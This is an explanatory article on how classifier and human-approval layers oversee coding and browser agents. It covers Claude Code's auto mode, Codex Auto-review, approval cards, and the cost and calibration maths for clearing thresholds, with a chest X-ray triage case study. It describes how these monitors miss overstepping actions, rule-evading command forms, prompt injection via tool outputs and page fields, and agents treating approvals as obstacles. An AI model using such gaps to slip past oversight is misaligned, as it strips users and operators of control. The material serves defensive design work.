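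The tier for project edits has exceptions too. Anthropic lists protected paths, such as Claude Code's own configuration, and the classifier checks any write to them even when an allow rule matches. If the agent saves a script in the project for a build server to run later, the classifier doesn't check the save but does check the commit or push that follows. The current rules block changes that would send secrets out of the repository when run.

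### Block rules and exceptions

The classifier is a language model with written instructions to judge a command by what it would do, however the agent packages it. If the agent writes a script and runs it, the classifier has to assess the script's contents. It treats several commands joined together as one action.

In March, Anthropic shipped more than twenty default block rules, in four groups:

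- destroying or leaking data, for example by overwriting shared code history or deleting cloud storage in bulk
- weakening security, for example by turning off logging or changing the agent's own permissions
- trusting unknown sources, for example by running code from an outside repository
- bypassing review or affecting other people, for example by deploying to production or changing jobs that the agent didn't create

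A few exceptions cover harmless actions that match a block rule, such as installing packages that the project already declares. Anthropic has since added many block rules, including one against disabling tests that guard security, and loosened others. In March, for example, the agent couldn't push directly to a project's main branch, but now it usually can.

Block rules are either hard or soft. Nothing the user writes can override a hard rule, and the built-in one blocks sending code or secrets outside the trusted environment. A user who wants to do that must leave auto mode or run the command themselves. A listed exception or a direct request from the user can override a soft rule, but Anthropic requires the request to describe the exact action. For example, "clean up the repo" doesn't authorise overwriting the shared history, but "force-push this branch" does.

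The classifier treats everything as outside except the working directory and the remote copies of the repository that the user set up before the session began. An organisation can add its own servers and storage to this trusted list. Claude Code ignores additions in the project's own settings files, because otherwise anyone who could commit to the repository could write exceptions for themselves.

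### Two classifier stages and their error rates

Auto mode uses the same model for both classifier stages. In the fast stage, the model is told to "err on the side of blocking" and outputs a single yes or no. If it flags the action, it runs again with the same prompt, except that the final instruction is to reason carefully. The system has already processed nearly all of that prompt, so the reasoning stage takes less compute.

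Anthropic published these error rates in March:

| Test set | Error measured | After the fast stage | After both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic staff | False blocks | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real actions that overstepped the user's request | Misses | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data | Misses | 1.8% | 5.7% |

Of 10,000 harmless calls, the fast stage would send 850 to the reasoning stage, which would clear 810 and block 40. Of 1,000 overstepping actions like those in the test, the fast stage would miss 66 and flag 934, but the reasoning stage would then clear 104 of those flagged, bringing total misses to 170. The two stages together would therefore produce about 21 times fewer false blocks than the fast stage alone, but about 2.6 times as many misses.

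A model misses more when it reasons longer, probably because it has more chance to read permission into something the user said. Most of the misses that the company examined were of this kind. For example, the model might treat one earlier approval of a similar action as standing consent. The company tried rewording the prompt but found no fix that did more good than harm.

All these figures come from the product's maker, and the most important one, the miss rate, is the least certain. If the classifier missed 9 of the 52 overstepping actions, the true miss rate for similar cases could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. The 6.6% doesn't correspond to a whole number of cases out of 52, so it may be an average over repeated runs. The article also doesn't make clear whether the 10,000 calls used for the false-block rate include the reads and edits that skip the classifier. If they do, the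 false-block rate among the commands it judges is higher than 0.4%.

The rates also describe an older version of the classifier, which ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 in March. The current version runs on Sonnet 5 by default, with more rules and some hardening after red-team tests. Anthropic did not give new per-stage rates when it announced the new default in August.

### What the classifier receives

Claude Code withholds the agent's explanations from the classifier. An agent trying to finish its task might write that "the user implicitly approved it earlier", which could mislead the classifier. Claude Code also withholds tool outputs, such as the contents of files and web pages, because an attacker can plant instructions in them. In the original design, Anthropic gave the classifier only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls.

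The company tested two alternatives. Adding the agent's messages and the tool outputs made the classifier worse at catching overstepping actions, perhaps because a longer transcript is harder to read and includes the agent's own framing. When the classifier received only the tool calls, it missed the fewest overstepping actions but blocked actions that users had plainly asked for.

Withholding tool outputs from the classifier makes it harder to tell where a value came from. If the agent cancels "job abc123" and the user never named that job, the classifier can't tell whether the agent found the ID in a list or made it up. Anthropic addresses one dangerous case with a later rule, under which the classifier blocks a command to delete a whole folder if the folder's location is given only as a variable it can't trace. The agent can try again with the full path written out.

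Claude Code now collects some extra facts itself and gives them to the classifier. Before a command that could discard unsaved work, it runs `git status` and shows the classifier whether there is any. The classifier also reads CLAUDE.md, a file of project instructions. Teams often keep that file in the repository, so anyone who can edit it can add text that the classifier will read.

The agent still reads tool outputs, so a separate probe scans them first. If the probe finds something that looks like an attack, it adds a warning to what the agent reads. Hidden instructions succeed only if they get past the probe, persuade the agent, and lead to a command that the classifier accepts without having read those instructions.

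Subagents need extra checks because a subagent receives its task from the main agent in the place where a user's message would normally be. Any made-up instructions from the main agent would therefore look as if the user had authorised them. To prevent this, Anthropic's classifier checks the task before the subagent starts, while it can still compare the task with the user's real messages. The classifier also checks each of the subagent's actions and reviews the full history at the end, in case something the subagent read has hijacked it. If the final check finds a problem, the main agent still receives the results, with a warning attached.

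### What happens after a block

False blocks are tolerable because the agent can carry on after a refusal. If errors are independent, a false-block rate of 0.4% gives a session with 300 harmless commands about a 70% chance of at least one false block. Long tasks would often fail if every false block stopped the work.

The original design gave the agent a reason for each refusal. Anthropic says that since version 2.1.208, the agent in most sessions receives only the fixed text "Blocked by classifier". A written reason can help an honest agent find an acceptable alternative, but it could also help a hijacked one work out what to disguise.

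Auto mode returns to manual approval after the classifier blocks 3 actions in a row or 20 in total. An allowed action resets the first count but not the second. Manual approval can last for just one prompt, because auto mode resumes once the user approves the prompted action. This makes it a weak safeguard if the user approves actions as readily as most of Anthropic's testers did.

Some automated runs have no user to ask. In March, Claude Code ended such a run when it reached either limit. Now it refuses the action and lets the agent continue, so those runs have no human step unless the operator adds one.

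### Where auto mode is the default

Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* introduced the feature as a research preview for Team plan customers. On August 14, 2026, auto mode became the default for new Claude Code sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans. In version 2.1.283 and later, interactive sessions in the terminal and the VS Code editor start in auto mode on every plan. Users and administrators can still choose another mode.

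Anthropic is also extending the default beyond Claude Code. In an update dated October 22, it said auto mode would become the default the following week in most Claude apps on the Pro, Max and Team plans. Enterprise administrators would get an email before the change reached their organisations.

### OpenAI's Auto-review

OpenAI released a comparable feature for its coding agent, Codex, in April 2026. It relies much more on the sandbox. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, Codex normally runs with network access off and can usually touch only the current workspace. Most actions run inside those limits without review.

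*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI's Codex files a request when it needs to leave the sandbox, for example to contact a website or run a command with wider access. A separate agent acts as the classifier and approves or denies the request. In OpenAI's illustrative snapshot, 720 of 10,000 actions led to a request. OpenAI trains the main agent to complete tasks, which may lead it to treat an approval as one more obstacle. The separate agent only has to decide whether the action should run.

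OpenAI's *Auto-review*, the product documentation, shows several differences from auto mode:

| | Auto mode | Auto-review |
|---|---|---|
| What the classifier judges | Actions that no rule or tier has settled | Requests that would otherwise pause for the user's approval |
| What it receives | User messages, tool calls, project instructions | User messages, tool calls, tool outputs, the agent's visible messages |
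| What the agent gets after a block | Usually a fixed text | A written reason and an order not to work around the block |
| When repeated blocks stop it | 3 in a row or 20 in total | 3 in a row or 10 of the last 50 reviews in one turn |
| What happens then | The user gets prompts again | Codex abandons the turn |

Auto-review gives its classifier more evidence than auto mode does and lets it run read-only checks, though the classifier rarely does. It can therefore trace where a job number came from, which auto mode's classifier often can't. But it also reads material that an attacker may have written. Both designs keep the agent's hidden reasoning from the classifier.

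A user can overrule a denial, but only for one retry of that exact action. The retry still goes through the classifier, which can deny it again if the policy doesn't let users approve that kind of action. Trębacz and colleagues report that Codex found an acceptable alternative after more than half of denials in OpenAI's internal use.

The researchers also report that the classifier approved 99.1% of real requests that users had approved. If all those requests were harmless, its false-block rate was about 0.9%. On synthetic tests, it missed 9.7% of overstepping actions and 0.7% of prompt-injection attacks. The 0.7% covers attacks that run an attacker's code, steal secrets or upload data. When the researchers added destructive deletions and data tampering, the miss rate for attacks rose to 9.8%, although they considered most of the extra misses too minor to block.

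OpenAI's 9.7% miss rate isn't comparable with auto mode's 17%, because OpenAI's overstepping cases were synthetic and Anthropic's came from real sessions. OpenAI's figures also date from April, and the company released a new version of Auto-review around the start of August, according to a footnote in Anthropic's announcement.

### Whether rules or a model should decide

AWS disagrees with both laboratories about what should make the final decision. According to its *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions*, deterministic logic, meaning fixed rules that always give the same answer to the same input, should decide which actions need approval. The rules can use changing facts, such as the time of day or a sudden burst of requests. A language model may assess an action, but the rules must check its assessment. AWS prefers rules because a model may read the same untrusted content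 as the agent, and an attacker could use that content to make a dangerous action look low-risk.

Anthropic and OpenAI let a model decide whether to allow an action when no fixed rule or sandbox limit already determines it. Trębacz and colleagues acknowledge that OpenAI's Auto-review "sacrifices determinism for expressivity" compared with traditional security systems. They don't expect systems of this kind ever to give firm guarantees, and OpenAI's testers found ways to mislead Auto-review into approving commands.

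Fixed rules resist persuasion and are easy to audit, but they usually match the form of a command rather than its meaning. Anthropic gives the example of a user who wants to approve every `git push` and writes a rule for commands that begin that way. The agent can still push with `git -C <dir> push`, which the rule doesn't match. A rule about pushes also can't distinguish a push the user asked for from one they didn't.

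A model can recognise both versions of the command as a push and compare them with the user's request, but its errors are hard to predict, and each check adds a delay and computing costs. Instructions can also disappear unnoticed. If a user writes "don't push" in the conversation, auto mode's classifier will enforce it, but the instruction can be lost when Claude Code condenses a long conversation to save space. Anthropic recommends a deny rule for anyone who needs a guarantee.

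AWS's objection applies more strongly to Auto-review than to auto mode, because Auto-review's classifier reads tool outputs. Auto mode's classifier doesn't, which removes the most direct route for an attack, but it still has to interpret commands that a hijacked agent may have written to look harmless.

AWS's baseline lets agents read freely but sends even low-risk writes to one reviewer. A coding agent makes such writes constantly, so following the baseline literally would bring back approval fatigue. But AWS also lets a reviewer approve a pattern once and allow later matches through, provided that the pattern names a specific command, type of parameter or resource. AWS rules out wildcard approvals, like the Python rules that many Claude Code users wrote, because they remove oversight from a whole class of operations.

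Whether fixed rules or a model is the better choice depends on the kind of action. A bank's payment agent performs a limited set of operations with named fields, such as recipient and amount, so fixed rules can cover nearly all of them. Shell commands can do almost anything and take endless forms, so a coding agent with only fixed rules will either interrupt people constantly or clear commands that nobody has assessed. A model is useful for these commands, as long as deny rules and a sandbox limit the damage when it is wrong.

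### What to show the reviewer

When the layer escalates an action, the reviewer has to judge it from what is on the screen. *The Verifiable Action Card* (Irshad, Mughees and colleagues, 2026) shows how an attacker can exploit this when an AI agent operates the user's browser. In one test, the user asks the agent to save a bank transfer as a draft. The page has a button labelled "Save draft", but hidden fields make it send 5,000 to an attacker's account. An ordinary approval prompt shows the user the same "Save draft" label.

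The researchers write θ(*a*) for the true parameters of action *a*, such as its recipient and amount, and σ for the description that the user reads. An ordinary prompt computes σ = f(ℓ, *m*), where ℓ is a label from the page and *m* is text from the model. The attacker can influence both, so σ can look harmless whatever θ(*a*) is. The researchers' alternative computes σ = g(θ(*a*), *I*), where *I* is the user's original instruction.

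Trusted code reads the form that the browser is about to submit and puts the actual destination, recipient, amount and any file on an approval card. The card also shows whether those details came from the user's instruction or from the page. It appears in the browser's own interface, where the page can't alter it, and its most prominent button is "Deny". When the user approves, the browser compares the outgoing request with the approved recipient and amount, and blocks the request if either has changed. Without that check, a page could display a trusted recipient and substitute another after the click.

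Irshad and colleagues tested the card on 24 scenarios, 13 of them attacks. Attacks succeeded in 78% of trials with no approval step, 72% with an ordinary prompt and 0% with the card. The agents completed about the same share of legitimate tasks in each condition (80%, 77% and 78%).

The study simulated the reviewer, so the 0% doesn't show how well people would do. The simulated reviewer denied every action that the card marked as high-risk, but trusted any harmless-looking label when given the ordinary prompt. A tired person might approve an action despite the card's warning. The test does show that the card displayed the information needed to stop these attacks, while the ordinary prompt usually didn't.

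AWS wants reviewers to have more than this, including the agent's chain of reasoning, its data sources and the possible consequences. The reasoning can help a reviewer understand an unusual request, but it could also persuade the reviewer when it shouldn't. Anthropic withholds the agent's explanations from its classifier because of the same risk. It seems best to put the reasoning on a separate page, clearly marked as the agent's account, and to build the main description from facts that other software has checked.

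Those facts are harder to get for a shell command than for a web form, because a command has no field that states its effect. The layer may have to do a dry run, open the script or query the system that the command would change. For the agent that proposed to delete three "old" disk snapshots, the reviewer's screen could show:

| Item | What the reviewer sees |
|---|---|
| Effect | Permanently deletes three snapshots; no tested copy found elsewhere |
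| Target | The full name, server, date and size of each snapshot |
| Origin | The engineer wrote "clear out what we don't need"; the agent chose these three |
| Reason for escalation | The request doesn't name any snapshot |

The layer should get the effect and target from the storage system and the origin from the engineer's actual message. If it can't determine whether another copy exists, the screen should show that this is unknown, because a reviewer may take a blank field to mean there is no problem.

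## Setting the threshold for clearing

A common way to choose which actions people review is to estimate how likely each one is to be harmful and clear those below a threshold. An organisation can set the threshold by weighing the harm from mistakes against the effort of reviews, or it can pick an error rate it will accept and find the threshold that meets it.

### The cost rule

Let *p* be the chance that an action is harmful, *H* the loss if it is, *r* the cost of one review and *h* the share of harmful actions that a reviewer stops. Clearing the action costs *pH* on average. Escalating it costs *r* for the review plus *p*(1 − *h*)*H* for the harm that the reviewer fails to stop. Ignoring harmless actions that the reviewer wrongly rejects, clearing is cheaper when

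*pH* < *r* + *p*(1 − *h*)*H*, which simplifies to *p* < *r*/(*hH*).

In other words, a review is worth paying for only if it prevents more than *r* of harm on average.

Suppose a review costs $2 of someone's time and a harmful action costs $50,000. If reviewers stop 80% of harmful actions, the threshold is 2/(0.8 × 50,000) = 0.00005, or 1 in 20,000. If they stop 13.6%, as the testers in Anthropic's study did, the threshold rises to about 0.0003, or 1 in 3,400.

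*Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) derives a version of this rule for models that decide for themselves whether to act. The model should escalate when its chance of being right is below 1 − *r*/*H*, the same threshold this rule gives for a perfect reviewer (*h* = 1). With the costs above, the model would have to be 99.996% sure before acting.

### Why weak review is worth repairing

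The rule clears more actions when reviewers are worse. That is correct for an organisation's current reviewers, but it's a poor reason not to improve them. Suppose an action has a 0.0002 chance of being harmful, which lies between the two thresholds. Clearing it costs $10 on average. Sending it to a reviewer who stops 13.6% of harmful actions costs $10.64, including $2 for the review. If the reviewer stops 80%, the total falls to $4. The organisation could then spend up to $8 per review before clearing became cheaper.

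The value of *h* also has to be estimated for the kind of action in question. If the choice is whether people should also check what a classifier would clear, *h* is roughly 5%, the share of the classifier's misses that Anthropic's testers caught, and the threshold rises to about 0.0008.

### How the number of escalations changes *h*

*h* may fall as the layer escalates more actions, because of approval fatigue. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) simulates this with 125 actions by coding agents, 83 of them dangerous. The simulated reviewer is perfect up to a set capacity, after which its reliability falls by two percentage points with each further review, to a minimum of 20%. The table shows the escalation rate that let the fewest dangerous actions run.

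| Reviewer's capacity | Best escalation rate | Dangerous actions that ran at that rate | Dangerous actions that ran with everything escalated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 reviews | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 reviews | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 reviews | 72% | 22% | 39% |

Escalating everything was worse than escalating about two-thirds of the actions, because the extra reviews tired the reviewer before some of the dangerous actions arrived. Turan says this result follows from the assumed fatigue curve and isn't a finding about real people. The mix of actions is also unusual, since few agents propose two dangerous actions for every safe one.

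The simple rule includes only the $2 of reviewer time that each escalation takes, but the simulation suggests that escalating one more action may also make the reviewer slightly worse at judging the others. Suppose a reviewer gets 100 actions a day, each with an expected loss of $50 if nobody stops it, and one more would lower *h* by a tenth of a percentage point. The reviewer would then let through an extra 0.001 × 100 × $50 = $5 of expected harm. The additional review therefore costs $7 in total, and with *h* at 0.8 the threshold rises from 0.00005 to about 0.00018.

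Errors that build on each other are a reason to clear less. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) models an agent whose unreviewed mistakes feed into its later actions. If *a* is the share of actions that run without review, *d* the expected harm from one such action by itself and *β* the strength of the knock-on effect, the average cost per action is

(1 − *a*)*r* + *ad*(1 + *βa*).

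The cost is lowest at *a* = (*r* − *d*)/(2*βd*), if this is between 0 and 1. Without knock-on effects, an agent whose expected harm per action is a third of the cost of a review should run with no review. In the book's example with knock-on effects, which implies a *β* of about 1.3, people should review about a fifth of the same agent's actions. The formula assumes that all actions are equally risky and that reviewers are perfect, so it can help decide how much to clear but not which actions.

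### Wrongful rejections

Reviewers also reject some harmless actions, and someone then has to redo the work or go without it. Let *w* be the share of harmless actions that a reviewer rejects and *F* the loss from each. Escalating now costs an extra (1 − *p*)*wF*, and clearing is cheaper when

*p* < (*r* + *wF*)/(*hH* + *wF*).

If reviewers wrongly reject 2% of harmless actions and each wrongful rejection costs $100, *wF* is $2. This doubles the threshold in the original example, from 0.00005 to about 0.0001. *F* is often small for a coding agent, because the agent can try another route, but it is much larger if a wrongful rejection delays a patient's treatment.

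### Two thresholds instead of one

A layer that can also block actions needs a second threshold. *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems* (Muric and Minton, 2026) analyses this design for any system that sorts cases into two classes. In this setting, the layer clears actions with a low probability of harm, blocks those with a high probability and escalates the rest. The organisation decides how many cases its reviewers can handle, and a search over pairs of thresholds finds the pair that performs best within that limit.

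When both kinds of mistake are equally bad, reviewers should get the cases closest to 50%, where the classifier is least sure. That is the wrong band for most agent actions, because running a harmful command usually costs far more than blocking a harmless one. The cost rule gives a better one. Blocking costs (1 − *p*)*F* on average. If reviewers never reject harmless actions, blocking is cheaper than escalating when

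*p* > (*F* − *r*)/(*F* + (1 − *h*)*H*).

With *r* = $2, *H* = $50,000 and *F* = $100, the thresholds are:

| Share of harmful actions a reviewer stops | Clear below | Block above |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.00004 | 0.98 |
| 80% | 0.00005 | 0.0097 |
| 13.6% | 0.0003 | 0.0023 |

Reviewers who catch every harmful action should see almost everything that isn't plainly safe. But if they miss a fifth of harmful actions, it's already better to block anything with a 1% chance of being harmful than to ask them about it. At about 2%, the gap between the thresholds for clearing and blocking disappears, and there's no point in escalating. This helps explain why auto mode in Claude Code blocks most of what it flags, although blocking makes sense only if the agent finds another way to do the work.

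Muric and Minton assume that reviewers are perfect, so their framework doesn't capture this effect. They measure performance with F1, a score from 0 to 1 that combines the share of positive cases found with the share of positive verdicts that are right. In their main simulation, the best F1 was about 0.93 when reviewers checked 20% of cases, and each further increase in review improved it by less. Using scores from their company's own record-matching system, they estimated that F1 would exceed 0.985 with under 3% of cases reviewed. They had no correct answers for those records, so the estimate assumes that the system's probabilities were right.

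### The risk-coverage curve

Organisations often can't put a dollar value on harm, but they can still compare thresholds using a risk-coverage curve, which is built from past actions with known outcomes. The layer ranks these actions from lowest to highest estimated risk. For each possible threshold, the curve shows the coverage, which is the share of actions that would be cleared, and the error rate among those actions. The error rate usually rises as the threshold lets through riskier actions.

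Zhu, Wang and Wen (2026), in *BatteryLake*, use such a curve to decide which facts that AI agents extract about battery experiments need a human check. If reviewers correct every mistake they see, the only remaining errors are among the accepted items:

residual error = coverage × error rate among cleared items.

For example, if a layer clears 6,000 of 10,000 actions and 0.5% of those cleared are harmful, 30 harmful actions run, which is 0.3% of all actions (0.6 × 0.005). The organisation can then choose the threshold with the highest coverage that keeps the residual error under its limit. Zhu and colleagues set stricter thresholds for important facts, such as a battery's chemistry, than for minor descriptive ones.

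If reviewers are imperfect, the harmful actions they approve add to the 30 cleared automatically. Suppose 5% of the 4,000 escalated actions, or 200, are harmful. If reviewers stop 80% of these, 40 get through, for a total of 70. If they stop 13.6%, 173 get through, for a total of 203. In the second case, a stricter clearing threshold could prevent at most 30 harmful actions, while better review could prevent up to 173.

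Researchers sometimes compare classifiers by the area under the curve, where smaller is better. Turan reports an area of 0.374 for a layer that scored actions with Claude Haiku and 0.351 in a single run with Claude Sonnet. These figures mean little outside the test set because the area depends on the share of actions that are dangerous. Two-thirds of the actions in this set were dangerous, so even a perfect ranking would score about 0.30 and a random one about 0.66. On a set with very few dangerous actions, a random ranking would score close to zero.

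### Calibration

The cost rule works only if the classifier is calibrated, meaning that about 1% of the actions it scores at 1% turn out to be harmful. Engineers check this by grouping past actions by score and counting the harmful ones in each group. If the actions scored at 1% are harmful 3% of the time, they can correct the scores before applying the threshold. Calibration is hard to check near a threshold of 1 in 20,000 because even a large group may contain no harmful actions.

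DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju prove that if a model's probabilities are consistently too high or too low, the resulting loss grows with the size of the bias. An overconfident model acts when it should escalate, and an underconfident one wastes reviewers' time. They also tested eight models on recorded human decisions, such as whether a lender approved a loan or a guest cancelled a hotel booking. Each model predicted the decision, then chose to act on its prediction or escalate. The researchers inferred the model's confidence from how often it escalated, and found overconfidence in 201 of 304 combinations of model and condition (66%).

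A clearing layer needs a separate calibration check for each type of action, because an average can hide large errors. GPT-5-mini's inferred confidence averaged 80%, close to its actual accuracy of 78%, but it underestimated its accuracy by as much as 38 percentage points on loans and overestimated it by up to 27 points on toxic comments.

Telling a model how much worse a wrong action is than escalating doesn't reliably make it follow the rule. When the prompt stated that a wrong action was four times as bad as escalating, Qwen3.5-9B made the right choice 63.9% of the time, compared with 62.0% without that information. Adding extended reasoning raised this to 78.8%. With both changes, GPT-5-mini improved from 64.7% to 87.1%. After Qwen3.5-9B was trained to work through the calculation, it was right almost every time when the prompt stated how likely the prediction was to be correct. Without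 that figure, it made up its own estimates, and its score fell to about 84%. Ordinary software can do the arithmetic, but a trustworthy probability is harder to get.

### Conformal risk control

Conformal risk control sets a threshold without needing calibrated probabilities. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, introduced it as a general method for limiting a model's average error, and *CORA* (2026) applies it to agents that operate phone apps. For a clearing layer it works as follows:

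1. Collect *n* past actions, separate from those used to build the classifier, and label each one harmful or harmless.
2. For each possible threshold, count the harmful actions that it would have cleared.
3. Add 1 to the count and divide by *n* + 1.
4. Use the highest threshold at which the result is no more than the target, *α*.

With 1,999 past actions and a target of 0.5%, the threshold may clear up to 9 harmful actions, because (9 + 1)/2,000 = 0.005. The method then guarantees that the next action has at most a 0.5% chance of being both harmful and cleared.

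The guarantee requires the new action to be exchangeable with the old ones, meaning that it is equally likely to have appeared anywhere among them. Its expected loss is then the average over all *n* + 1 actions. Nobody knows yet whether the new action is harmful, so the method adds 1 to the count of harmful actions cleared, as if the new action were one of them. Because of this added 1, a very low target requires many past actions. A target of 0.00005 requires at least 19,999, even if the threshold would have cleared none of the harmful ones.

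The target limits the residual error from clearing, which can be low because harmful actions are rare. If only 0.3% of actions are harmful, a layer that cleared everything would meet a 0.5% target. To limit the miss rate, an organisation has to run the method on harmful actions alone. With the 52 real cases of overstepping that Anthropic used to test auto mode, a 5% target would allow one miss, and the lowest achievable target would be about 1.9%.

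The guarantee is also an average over both the new case and the random choice of calibration cases, according to *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024), so a particular threshold can do worse than the target. Angelopoulos and colleagues ran a test on images of growths in the gut, aiming to miss no more than 10% of the affected area. Over 1,000 random splits of the data, the average missed was 9.87%, with a standard deviation of 1.14 percentage points. If the results were spread evenly around the average, the measured rate exceeded 10% in nearly half of the splits, though some of that variation came from the limited number of test images. The average can also hide differences between types of action, such as almost no errors on file edits and many on deletions.

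Exchangeability is the assumption most likely to fail for AI agents. A new model version, a new tool or an attacker who studies the layer can make future actions differ from past ones, and the guarantee then no longer holds. *Non-Exchangeable Conformal Risk Control* (2023) extends the method to cases where the assumption fails, but an organisation would still need to notice that its agents' actions had changed.

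Another condition is that raising the clearing threshold can never reduce the loss. The number of harmful actions cleared meets this condition, because clearing more actions can't lower it. The error rate among cleared actions can fall when many harmless actions are added, and total cost can fall because fewer actions are reviewed, so neither meets the condition. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) warns that the original method can fail arbitrarily badly for losses that don't meet it, and provides guarantees for some of them. It also covers setting several parameters at once, which a layer with two thresholds would require.

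Finally, the method assumes the labels are correct. Turan had a language model label the 125 actions in the role of three reviewers. The cautious reviewer labeled 45 of them safe, and the pragmatic one labeled 87 safe. Real people may disagree less, but a threshold calibrated on one reviewer's labels could clear actions that another would have stopped.

### Choosing a threshold for normal chest X-rays

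Chest radiography is a well-documented example of how a threshold affects both workload and missed findings. In *Performance of AI to exclude normal chest radiographs to reduce radiologists' workload*, Schalekamp, van Leeuwen and colleagues (2024) tested whether software could identify normal X-rays so that radiologists would not have to report them. They used consecutive X-rays taken at two Dutch hospitals during two weeks of October 2016. After they excluded repeat examinations, children, bedside X-rays and unsuitable images, 1,670 remained.

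Three chest radiologists independently sorted the images into five categories, and a majority vote decided most cases. They judged 479 images to be normal and the rest to have findings that were clinically irrelevant (332), relevant (339), urgent (501) or critical (19). The software, Lunit INSIGHT CXR3, gave each image a score from 0 to 100 for each of ten abnormalities. The researchers subtracted the image's highest score from 100 to get a "normality" score, and the software cleared the image if that score was above a threshold.

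They compared the manufacturer's default threshold with a conservative one, chosen so that the software would flag 95% of all images with any abnormality.

| | Conservative | Default |
|---|---|---|
| Images cleared | 314 | 753 |
| Normal | 254 | 442 |
| Clinically irrelevant findings | 45 | 202 |
| Clinically relevant findings | 11 | 81 |
| Urgent findings | 4 | 28 |
| Critical findings | 0 | 0 |
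| Reduction in X-rays to report | 15.1% | 36.2% |

The conservative threshold cleared 53% of the normal X-rays. The 15.1% reduction in workload is smaller because most X-rays weren't normal, and because the researchers included bedside, children's and incomplete images in the total workload. Coverage was 18.8%, and 4 of the 314 cleared images (1.3%) had urgent findings. The residual error for urgent findings was therefore 0.24% of all images, compared with 1.7% at the default threshold.

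The default threshold clears 439 images that the conservative one does not, and 24 of them, about 1 in 18, have urgent findings. Among the 314 images that the conservative threshold clears, about 1 in 79 has an urgent finding. Moving to the default would more than double the number of images cleared, but the extra images would be over four times as likely to contain something urgent.

Even the conservative threshold may be too loose under the cost rule. Suppose reading an X-ray costs $10 and radiologists would catch 90% of the urgent findings in these images. Reading all 314 would be worthwhile if missing an urgent finding cost more than about $870. The case for clearing them is stronger if the missed findings are less serious than the label suggests, or if radiologists are scarce, because reading a normal X-ray may then delay a sick patient's report.

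The four missed findings differed widely in importance. One was a mass near the root of the left lung, which all three radiologists had called urgent and a CT scan confirmed. The others were a possible small infection, suspected minor scarring from tuberculosis, and a nodule that earlier CT scans had shown to be stable and probably a lymph node. Only two of the three radiologists had called each of these urgent. The researchers think the software may have missed the mass because it wasn't designed to recognise normal X-rays and doesn't look for every abnormality.

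The study has two weaknesses as a guide to choosing a threshold. The researchers picked the conservative threshold using the same images on which they measured its performance, so it might do worse on new ones. They also counted only four missed urgent findings, so the true rate of such misses among cleared images could plausibly be from about 0.3% to 3%.

### The 2026 evidence review

In *Autonomous chest x-ray image classification, capabilities and prospects*, Vasilev, Bazhin and colleagues (2026) reviewed 11 studies published up to 2025, including the Dutch one. They estimate that software flags 97.8% of abnormal X-rays and clears 94.8% of normal ones. The second estimate is very uncertain, with a confidence interval from 53.0% to 99.7%. They conclude that the technology is ready for clinical use, but rate the certainty of the evidence as low. Only two of the studies were prospective,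 and they ran the larger one themselves, on 575,549 X-rays in Moscow.

The review's main figure, that software can clear 42.3% of X-rays on average, isn't reliable. Vasilev and colleagues call it a weighted average, but it matches the simple average of the 12 datasets, which gives a study of 810 images as much influence as one of 1.3 million. They also entered the wrong number for the Dutch study, using the share of normal X-rays cleared (53%) instead of the share of all X-rays cleared (18.8%). They made the same mistake with a Danish study, in which the software cleared 28% of normal X-rays but cut the total workload by only 7.8%. Correcting both entries lowers the average to about 38%.

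Some of the accuracy figures have problems too. The reviewers reconstructed most of the error counts from published percentages. They list 225 abnormal images for the Dutch study, but the study reports 1,191. For the Moscow study, they list no false alarms among 315,201 normal X-rays, which is hard to believe.

The individual studies are more informative than the averages. In an Indian dataset of about a million X-rays, the software cleared 99.8% of images but missed a third of the abnormal ones. The residual error was still only 0.1%, because abnormal images were rare. At visa screening centres in the United Arab Emirates, software cleared 71.5% of images and missed 3.8% of the abnormal ones. The review also found that software did better in the general population than among hospital patients. A threshold chosen at a screening centre may therefore not suit a hospital, because images from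 the two settings may not be exchangeable.

### Why demanding high sensitivity for every disease shrinks the saving

Requiring software to catch at least 95% of cases of every disease before it may clear an X-ray can reduce the number it clears, though the requirement seems natural. *Doctor's Orders* (Schweikhard, Kosanke and colleagues, 2024) shows this with a test of a commercial product, InferRead DR Chest, on X-rays of 477 patients at a German university hospital. For each of seven conditions, including pneumonia, fractures and tumours, the researchers set the threshold low enough to catch at least 95% of cases.

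When the software checked for one condition at a time, it correctly ruled it out in about 41% of patients and missed one case on average. When it checked for all seven at once, it correctly cleared only 5 patients (about 1%) and missed a finding in another 8.

Most of the saving disappeared because a single false alarm keeps an X-ray in the queue. At these thresholds, the software falsely flagged each condition in an average of 56% of the patients who didn't have it. If a patient with none of the seven conditions had a 44% chance of passing each check, and the checks were independent, the chance of passing all seven would be 0.44⁷, or about 0.3%. The actual figure was 1.6% (5 of 310 such patients), probably because false alarms tended to affect the same patients.

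The size of the loss depends on how good the checks are. If the check for each condition gives a false alarm 5% of the time, about 70% of healthy patients would pass all seven. A hospital can also set one threshold for any abnormality, as the Dutch researchers did, or require very high sensitivity only for the most dangerous conditions.

The same arithmetic applies to a layer that clears an agent's action only if it passes every criterion. Seven independent checks that each flag 5% of harmless actions would together stop about 30% of them. If each check flagged 0.4%, they would stop less than 3%. Adding a check therefore makes sense only if it catches harmful actions that the others miss, or if it rarely stops harmless ones.

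## Measuring the review time saved

The review time that a clearing threshold saves depends on how long people used to spend on the cleared actions and how much new work the clearing layer creates. Vendors usually report the number of prompts avoided, which is easier to count but can greatly overstate the time saved.

### The full account

Let *N* be the number of actions that people reviewed before the layer existed, and *t* the average time they spent on each. With the layer in place, people spend an average of *e* on each of *E* escalated actions, *b* on dealing with each of *B* wrongly blocked actions, and *a* on each of *A* cleared actions that they audit afterwards. Then

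time saved = *Nt* − *Ee* − *Bb* − *Aa*.

All *N* old reviews count as avoided, even for actions the layer still escalates, because *Ee* already includes the entire new review.

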